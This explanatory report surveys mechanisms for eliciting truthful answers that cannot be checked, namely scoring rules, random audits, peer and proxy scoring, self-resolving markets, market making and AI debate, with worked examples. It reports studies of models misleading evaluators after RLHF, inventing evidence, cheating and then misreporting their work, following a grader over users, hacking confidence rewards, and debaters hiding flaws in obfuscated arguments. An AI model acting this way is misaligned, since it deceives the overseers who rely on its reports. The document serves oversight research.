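# Debate, Peer Prediction, Bayesian Truth Serum and Scoring Rules: Ways to Elicit Truths That Cannot Be Checked

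## Why answers that cannot be checked need special incentives

Truth elicitation is the problem of getting people or machines to report what they know when nobody can check the answer. Economists have designed payment rules for it since the early 2000s, for use in surveys, product reviews and peer grading. AI researchers now face the same problem because AI systems produce work that the people responsible for them cannot judge. Their best-known proposal is AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Among the payment rules, proper scoring rules pay for a probability forecast according to what turns out to be true. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum don't need the outcome because they compare each report with the reports of others.

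Suppose a developer asks an AI system whether the company's next model is safe to release. The system runs hundreds of experiments and reports that the risk is low. Staff can rerun the code and check the arithmetic, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the experiments measured the right thing, or whether ten findings that agree all rest on one doubtful assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and that humans judge with systematic errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose an early mistake, but here a mistaken report could lead the developer to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error, even if the system that wrote the report was not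 trying to deceive anyone.

Some AI research can be checked automatically. For example, Anthropic has built automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8 that try to repair one safety failure at a time, and their repairs are scored on a benchmark rather than judged by a human reader. If the benchmark measures the right thing, rewarding high scores is enough. The mechanisms in this report are for cases where no such benchmark exists.

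### What a reward for approval teaches

Training a system to get higher grades from reviewers rewards work that looks good to them, whether or not it is correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, works roughly this way. A wrong answer with a convincing argument gets the same grade as a right one, so training does not favor the right one, and on hard questions a convincing argument may be easier to produce than a right answer.

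In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF raised their approval of the models' output by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but barely changed its correctness. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

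*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) removed correctness from the reward altogether. Small language models played prosecutor in cases from historical London trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. The reward was the change in a second model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors' invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest techniques such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts in belief. The reward treated a shift in belief the same whether it came from honest argument or from invented claims.

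*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point theoretically. It considers an evaluator who rewards whatever answer the evaluator thinks most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. The risk remains even if the grading during training is flawless. An agent that predicts whether code is correct behaves identically to one that predicts what the engineer will say about the code, until they encounter a bug the engineer would miss. A good payment rule can therefore make honesty the best policy during training, but it cannot guarantee what the agent does elsewhere. This limit applies to every mechanism that rewards behaviour alone, including the ones described in later sections.

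*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A quick and admittedly tentative test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But peralice at first took the automated grader's warnings for false alarms, because the model's account of its own work was so plausible. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed from those in the code.

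### The elicitation problem

Economists describe this situation as one in which a principal wants information that agents have. Each agent receives a private signal and sends the principal a report, which may not match the signal. The principal pays each agent by a rule announced beforehand. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a journal editor who cannot verify any single referee's review but can compare reviews from several referees.

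If the truth will come out soon, the principal should wait and pay for accuracy, and Lehmann advises against more elaborate schemes in that case. Often the truth will not come out, so payment cannot depend on it. Nobody observes the effects of a policy that was never adopted, a forecaster will die before a forecast for the next century can be checked, and an expert who correctly predicts a global catastrophe may not survive to be paid. A flat fee gives the agent no reason to lie, but also no reason to do the work, such as reading a long document carefully.

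The standard model also assumes that agents care only about the payment, not about what the principal does with the answer. Lehmann contrasts this with a political adviser who slants her advice to suit her own views. An AI system with a stake in whether its successor gets released would be in the adviser's position, and the payment would have to outweigh that stake.

A language model has no use for money, so *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the payments of an economic mechanism as rewards in training and as scores in evaluation. In training, the developer adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely, which works even if the model doesn't want anything. If honest answers earn the highest reward, training pushes the model towards honesty and doesn't push it away once it is honest. A model may also work out, while answering,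 what would score well, and answer accordingly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence of that second route. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged. Versions from late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more than early versions did, even against the wishes of users or developers. In a separate illustration, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after coming across a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even numbers. Incentives therefore affect how these systems behave, including incentives nobody meant to create.

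UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* recommends treating AI systems as strategic agents, in the hope that safety methods will then survive improvements in capability. A method that relies on the model being too weak to find a loophole stops working when the model gets stronger, but if honesty is the agent's best strategy, more skill at finding the best strategy does no harm. The agenda also lists ways the economics may not fit. Training can change an AI system's goals, whereas economists usually take an agent's goals as given. AI systems might show one another their code or reasoning, and so make binding commitments that people cannot. And a well-known result in favour of simple linear contracts assumes that no action open to the agent could severely harm the principal, which is in question here. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*,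 the first grants from its £27 million programme include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested players produce a good outcome.

### An example: checking a document

One numerical example will serve throughout. Several models each check the same document. The document is sound with probability 0.8 and flawed with probability 0.2. If it is flawed, a checker sees "flawed" with probability 0.7 and misses the flaw otherwise. If it is sound, the checker still sees "flawed" with probability 0.1, a false alarm. All the checkers know these numbers, and they err independently of one another once the state of the document is fixed. Multiplying out gives the chance of each combination for a single checker:

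| | Checker sees "flawed" | Checker sees "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document is flawed | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Document is sound | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

A checker therefore sees "flawed" 22% of the time. When that happens, the probability that the document really is flawed is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.636. The probability that a peer looking at the same document also sees "flawed" is then 0.636 × 0.7 + 0.364 × 0.1 = 0.482.

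For a checker who sees "sound", the probability of a flaw drops to 0.06 / 0.78, or about 0.077, and the chance that a peer sees "flawed" is 0.077 × 0.7 + 0.923 × 0.1 = 0.146.

Because 0.482 is below one half, a checker who sees a flaw believes that a peer probably saw nothing wrong, even though she also believes that the document is probably flawed. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) identifies two main difficulties in the field. One is getting honest reports from agents who, like this checker, expect to be in the minority. The other is stopping agents from all giving random or identical answers.

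### What it means for honesty to pay

A guarantee that "honesty pays" can be strong or weak, and the differences matter a good deal in what follows.

Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the other agents do. Suppose the principal will eventually learn whether the document is sound or flawed and awards one point for a correct verdict. A checker who saw "flawed" expects 0.636 points for saying "flawed" and 0.364 for saying "sound", whatever the other checkers say.

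A truthful equilibrium is a weaker requirement, under which no agent gains by lying if all the others are honest. Suppose the truth never comes out, and the principal awards two points when a checker and a peer both say "flawed" and one point when both say "sound". With an honest peer, a checker who saw "flawed" expects 2 × 0.482 = 0.964 points for reporting it and 0.518 for saying "sound". A checker who saw "sound" also does better by saying so. But if the peer always says "sound", reporting a flaw earns nothing.

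In an approximate equilibrium, an agent may gain by lying, but never more than some small amount, written ε. If the rule instead gives a flat one point for any match, the checker who saw "flawed" expects 0.482 points for honesty and 0.518 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium only up to an ε of about 0.036. Whether this gap matters depends on the agent. A person might not notice it, but a model trained for a long time on the same reward could well find it.

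In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports are useless because they do not depend on what anyone saw. Under the flat rule, if every checker always says "sound", they always match, so no single checker gains by answering differently. They also earn more than honest checkers, who match only 77% of the time. A proof that a truthful equilibrium exists therefore does not show that agents will end up in it. Kong and Schoenebeck call a mechanism "focal" if its truthful equilibrium pays the agents more in total than any other equilibrium.

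### Three things "truth" can mean

In this literature, a report is usually called "truthful" if it matches what the agent believes. This is honesty, which differs from accuracy, or whether the belief matches the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests language models for honesty by comparing their statements with their beliefs, and separately measures accuracy by comparing their beliefs with the facts. A model's "belief" here means an answer that it gives consistently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

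The checker who misses a flaw and reports "sound" is honest but wrong. This happens with 30% of flawed documents, and paying for honesty will not fix it. Fixing it requires better checkers, more effort from them, or a way to pool several reports. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives true answers whenever it gives honest ones. So for very capable systems, honesty might be most of what the principal needs.

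A report can match both the reporter's belief and the facts and still leave something out. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) borrows an older example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A checker who says "flawed" but withholds the page where the flaw appears does something similar. If the principal asks only for a one-word verdict, the payment can reward only that verdict. With a fuller report, the payment rule can also reward completeness, and Qiu and colleagues designed their rule to penalise answers that leave information out.

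### Two ways to make up for the missing check

Debate keeps a judge but is meant to give the judge less to check. If a document is too long for the judge to check in full, one model might say that it is flawed and point to page 14, another might defend that page, and the judge would read only page 14. This works only if there is something the judge can check and the debaters can find it, and it fails when the judge believes the more persuasive debater instead of the correct one. The other mechanisms don't need anyone to judge the content. The principal may see only the agents' verdicts or probabilities, which the payment rule compares with one another or with some stand-in for the truth. These mechanisms require a known or learnable relation between an agent's signal and whatever the rule compares the agent's report with. They fail when agents agree for some reason other than the state of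 the document.

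## Scoring rules, random audits and stand-ins for the truth

Most schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check grew out of an older scheme for answers that can be checked later. Suppose the principal asks each checker for the probability that a document is flawed, and will later find out whether it is. Paying each checker the probability she gave to the true outcome would reward exaggeration. Under this rule, a report of 0.9 earns 0.9 if the document is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound. A checker who saw "flawed" puts the probability of a flaw at 0.636, so she expects to earn 0.537 if she reports that number and 0.636 if she reports 1.

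A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast has the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If r is the reported probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the rule pays

1 − (r − x)²

To see why it is proper, take a forecaster whose real belief is p. With probability p the event happens and she loses (1 − r)². Otherwise she loses r². Her expected loss is

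p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty about the event, and her report can't change it. The other term, (p − r)², is zero if she reports p, and any other report lowers her expected score by that amount. The checker who saw "flawed" expects to score 0.769 if she reports honestly, 0.070 less if she says 0.9, and 0.132 less if she claims certainty. Her expected score doesn't depend on the other checkers' reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

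The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Like the quadratic rule, it is strictly proper, but the two can rank inaccurate forecasts differently. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 0.7. On average, the quadratic rule scores a forecast of 0.79 higher than one of 0.6 because 0.79 is closer to 0.7, while the logarithmic rule scores 0.6 higher. The logarithmic rule's penalties also have no limit, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

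Lehmann points out that these proofs assume the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever the outcome, so a forecaster who dislikes risk will move her report towards 0.5.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Because a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer, the model tends to become overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the usual score. To measure calibration, the paper grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. On HotpotQA,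 whose questions require facts from several passages, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

A model that chooses its own answer can also choose how predictable its success will be. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states p honestly, the reward of Damani and colleagues averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model should always give the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this. If the model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 points for correctness and loses 0.5 through the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0. Under this reward, the deliberately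 wrong answer beats any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it arises when models train on practical datasets. The quadratic rule also permits it if the rule has more weight than the point for correctness. They prove which combinations are safe, and connect them to a quiz that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. To maximize the expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. Averaging the quiz score over many values of t, with any positive weights, produces a safe reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses confidence that the model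 states during its reasoning.

All this training needs an answer key. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration gap was 0.21 on six sets of questions unlike the training questions. That is much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training, but far worse than the 0.03 on familiar material. For questions with no key, a developer would have to hope that the improved calibration carries over.

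### Checking a few answers at random

Honesty remains a dominant strategy even if the principal checks only some questions, as long as every question has some chance of being checked and the agent can't predict which ones the principal will pick. In Lehmann's example, a principal asks whether ten studies would replicate but can repeat only one.

Suppose the principal checks 1% of documents and pays nothing for the rest. The expected payment for every possible report falls by a factor of 100, so the best report stays the same. But the checker who exaggerates from 0.636 to 0.9 now loses only 0.0007 in expected payment, which may be too little to matter. To restore the original incentive, the principal has to multiply the payment for a checked report by 100. The average payment then returns to its level under full checking, but the standard deviation of payments rises from 0.13 to about 7.8,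 because nearly all reports earn nothing and a few earn a lot.

The principal can remove most of this noise by paying every checker a fixed 0.77 and, for audited reports, adding 100 times the difference between the actual score and 0.77. The incentive stays the same, and the standard deviation falls to 1.3. The remaining noise depends on the number of audits, however many reports come in. So a developer who trains a model this way learns about as much from 10,000 reports with 100 audits as from 100 fully checked reports.

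The audit also has to find the truth, or the agent will learn to predict the auditor's mistakes. If the agent can recognise the kinds of question that nobody can audit, it has no incentive to answer them truthfully, however large the rewards on other questions, and these are the hard-to-supervise tasks that most need an incentive.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An outcome can be a poor basis for payment even if it always becomes known. Lehmann notes that a forecaster whom a firm will pay only if the firm survives does best to report a zero probability of bankruptcy.

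The forecast may also influence the event. Most work on scoring rules still assumes that it doesn't, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption back to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Suppose depositors read a famous forecaster, and a bank will fail with probability 0.1 + 0.8r if she publishes r as the probability of failure. The only forecast that is accurate once published is 0.5, but it gives her an expected quadratic score of 0.75, the lowest she can get. If she publishes 0, the bank fails with probability 0.1 and her expected score is 0.90. If she publishes 1, the bank fails with probability 0.9 and her expected score is also 0.90. She therefore scores best by making the outcome as predictable as she can, and scores equally well whether she makes the bank likely to fail or likely to survive.

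Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the problem is general, in that the report with the highest expected score usually doesn't match what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that bring the best report as close to an accurate one as they like, provided the forecast has only a limited influence. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows in a model with audits that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that deters it.

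Scoring advice raises a similar problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The principal then takes that action and observes what happens. Under the plain quadratic rule, an expert who recommends a treatment that works 60% of the time, and forecasts that rate, expects a score of 0.76, but one who recommends a treatment that never works, and says so, is certain to score 1. This matters for an AI system that forecasts whether a model is safe to release, because its forecast will help decide whether the model is released. What a developer should want to reward in such cases is on UK AISI's list of open problems.

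### Scoring against the crowd

If the truth x is never revealed, the principal can score the report r against a stand-in z. Suppose the forecaster expects z to be m on average. By the proof above, her expected loss is (m − r)² plus the variance of z, so her best report is m. She therefore does best by reporting her own belief p only if m equals p. Witkowski and colleagues call a stand-in unbiased when this holds, and prove that the quadratic rule is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased.

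Their candidate is the crowd's average forecast, an approach called proxy scoring. In the checking example, the plain average fails the test. A checker who saw "flawed" believes a peer will see the same with probability 0.482. If her peers are honest, she expects their average forecast to be about 0.482 × 0.636 + 0.518 × 0.077 = 0.35. Her best report is therefore 0.35, although her own estimate is 0.636. The average is biased because most of her peers know no more than she does and none of them has seen her signal.

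A better summary of the same reports would fix this. In a large group of honest checkers, about 70% see a flaw if there is one and 10% if there isn't, so a principal who knows these rates can tell almost perfectly whether the document is flawed. Scoring against that conclusion is nearly as good as scoring against the truth. Witkowski and colleagues move in this direction by pushing the average away from one half, towards 0 or 1. They tested this on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions. When there were few questions, the method identified the more accurate forecasters about as well as true outcomes did. The test covered measurement but not incentives, since the forecasters weren't paid according to the crowd's opinion. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some bias will remain and that dishonest equilibria exist.

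Lehmann's review cites one direct test of the incentive, by Atanasov and colleagues in 2025. In that test, proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. Paying people for agreeing with one peer's report is even cruder, and peer prediction is designed to fix that method.

### Scoring one group against another

Reciprocal scoring divides forecasters into separate groups and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The danger is that forecasters can match each other without careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if their forecasts match. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all build a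 serious model and arrive at 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, only the 500 million forecast remains an equilibrium, because they must do the work too to match her.

So a forecaster must believe that the other team is diligent and unbiased and will find whatever she has found. Suppose she has read an obscure article in a foreign language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the payment depends on that team's median, so one discovery helps only if the discoverer convinces the others. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information freely. They also recommend hiding who is on which team, since two friends on opposite sides could agree on a number.

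In their main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three payment schemes. One group competed for $100 bonuses on Brier scores. Another competed for the same bonuses by trying to match a panel of experts, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy played no part. The main measure was the squared error of each person's central forecast, standardised so that lower is better:

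| Payment scheme | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery (p = 0.001) and was statistically indistinguishable from the Brier score (p = 0.40). On the full range, which also included people's 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates, it was somewhat worse than the Brier score (p = 0.03). Participants spent similar amounts of time on the survey under reciprocal scoring and the Brier score.

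This is good evidence that people will work to match a respected stand-in, but much weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself, because the participants did not predict one another. They tried to match a separate panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who were competing to predict real outcomes accurately. Lehmann notes that participants may well have thought the panel was closer to the truth than they were themselves, which makes honesty attractive, and that the design resembles proxy scoring more than two equal groups scoring each other.

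A second study did use two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each to estimate how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' rankings for 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement between teams does not guarantee accuracy. Their pooled forecast for total deaths that year, without any new policy, was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they estimated the difference at only 15% on average.

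### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders move a price that stands for a probability, and the market pays them when the event is decided. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with the last trader's forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the previous forecast was r₀, a trader who reports r earns

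z ln(r/r₀) + (1 − z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀))

where z is the final forecast. The last few traders have nobody far enough behind them to serve as a reference, so they get a flat fee instead.

Suppose the market on a document opens at 0.2, and the first checker sees "flawed" and moves it to 0.636. If the final forecast is 0.95, she earns 1.06. If it is 0.05, she loses 0.69. If she had left the market at 0.2, she would have earned nothing either way. This is how the design deals with uninformative equilibria. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everybody earns zero.

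The later traders see her report, which tempts her to mislead them. The rule also pays more when two forecasts agree that something is nearly certain than when they agree that it is a toss-up, so she may gain by exaggerating. Hiding her report would bring back the other temptation, to shade it towards the prior as in the crowd example. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both temptations disappear if the final trader can draw on enough signals that she doesn't have. Her influence shrinks exponentially with the number of those signals. For the checkers in the running example, their formula guarantees strict honesty with 15 later signals. If the principal wanted to score 20 checkers on average, the market would close with probability 1/35 after each report.

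The trader has to believe that all the later traders will be honest, that they started from the same prior, and that their signals are independent once the state of the document is fixed. Fifteen copies of one model with the same blind spot wouldn't have independent signals, so their agreement would add little to the first copy's report. The market also has an odd equilibrium in which everyone swaps the meanings of "flawed" and "sound". Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments and call empirical tests the most important next step.

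### Predicting where a person's opinion will settle

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* uses a human's eventual opinion as the stand-in for the truth. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model is rewarded for finding an argument that moves the person's opinion away from that prediction. The first model then revises its prediction, and the two repeat this until no argument makes a difference. The developer keeps the first model and discards the second. Training therefore rewards the first model for reporting its own belief only if the person would reach the same belief after hearing the arguments. If a false argument would persuade the person in the end, training rewards the model for giving the false answer.

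The second model must also be short-sighted, optimizing only for the effect of its current argument. A model that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because detecting whether a model plans over several steps at all may be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without a human. A model gave a probability, a second copy of the same model argued for changing it, and the exchange ran for up to ten rounds or until the probability settled. On five sets of factual and ethical questions, Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average over their first answers. GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and both open-weight GPT models lost accuracy on four of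 the five sets. Since the comparison was with a first answer, part of the gain may simply come from more time to think. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, so their test leaves out bad faith, the case the proposal is meant for.

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making requires more of the human than debate does. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without trusting whoever presented them. A debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, and may be able to do that even when a question's full solution is far too long to read.

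## Debate: how a weak judge can make honesty the winning strategy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to grade. The game goes as follows:

1. Two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
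4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. After training, a developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening halfway could easily choose wrongly, so the debate continues until one debater has no reply that might change the judge's mind. The debaters follow only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both play well, the way that line ends is evidence about the whole tree.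 Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate professionals' moves can watch two of them play one game and conclude that the winner is probably stronger.

All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies can expect to lose, and training should push both debaters towards the truth. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

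### Checking one step out of 1,024

Suppose the document in the running example is a ledger with 1,024 entries and a closing balance, and the judge has time to check only one addition. Alice says the closing balance is right and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must now state the balance after entry 512. If the closing balance is wrong, then whatever figure she gives, either it doesn't follow from the opening balance or the closing balance doesn't follow from it. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice states the balance in the middle of that half, and they repeat this. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds one entry is left for the judge to check.

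If the only mistake is at entry 700 and Alice otherwise follows the books, Bob picks entries 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on down to entry 700. Alice could state a false balance earlier, but that would only move the false step. If the closing balance is right, she gives the true balances and wins whichever halves Bob picks. A ledger with a million entries would take 20 rounds.

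To name the correct half, Bob must know the true balances, so he has to add up the ledger himself. The judge needs to do only one addition because Bob has done all 1,024. The method also requires each step to have a single correct result, so it fails for computations that involve chance.

A human judge has limited time, so it matters how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which Alice writes out the result of every step and Bob points to one that he disputes. For a computation built from s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations. The paper proves that for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

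### What a judge with little time can decide

The ledger game is one case of a general theorem by Irving and colleagues. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If an agent offers a solution and H checks it, H can handle the class of problems called NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. With more statements, the question is whether

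∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, can Alice make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she can make a further statement x₂, and so on, until H decides question q in her favour?

If the number of statements may also grow polynomially, this pattern covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps. This is because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this form, and when both debaters play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. For example, counting the primes with up to 100 binary digits directly would mean going through about 10³⁰ candidates, but Alice and Bob could settle a dispute about the total by halving the range about 100 times, after which H tests one number.

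Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy is useful because it shows that a weak judge need not limit strong debaters. But the theorem takes the judge, H, as given, so if a false statement would fool H, optimal play includes making it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the game with human debaters and judges, and found several tricks that they could fix. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. Their remedy is to let the opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. Debaters also exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who favours the forecast that turned out closer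 will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Proper scoring rules solve this, as they do for a single forecaster.

They could not fix what they call obfuscated arguments. The theorem about PSPACE puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, but real debaters have limits that a dishonest one can exploit. For example, a quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has prime factors other than itself, but doesn't find them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. Finding out would require finding a factor, and no known method can do this in practice for a number of that size. To win the halving game, Bob would need to choose correctly about a thousand times in a row. The judge will almost certainly end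 up checking a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, just as Alice said.

The same thing can happen without cryptography. Suppose Alice supports a false verdict with 1,000 sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false. If neither debater knows which, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the judge let Bob win just for saying that there is probably a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat a true argument of the same length by saying the same thing. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that passes every spot check, and two debaters who disagree about the chance of a hidden mistake.

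Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the honest side can show that its own proof is much easier to check. They found no such difference in the physics questions their debaters argued about. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, a debater picks many supporting sub-claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. With ten such sub-claims, someone defending a wrong answer can expect about five to be false, without knowing which five. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. The later protocols build on these two options.

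### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, must write out the whole argument. She and the other debater, Bob, receive a question and a plan for answering it. In one example, the plan is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some of its instructions call for human judgment, such as leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice carries out the plan and records every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the plan calls for judgment. Bob may point to one step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

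If the plan takes T steps, the honest debater needs work proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. That is little more work than following the plan. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the plan is. Bob can always find any flaw because every step is written down and he can redo each one.

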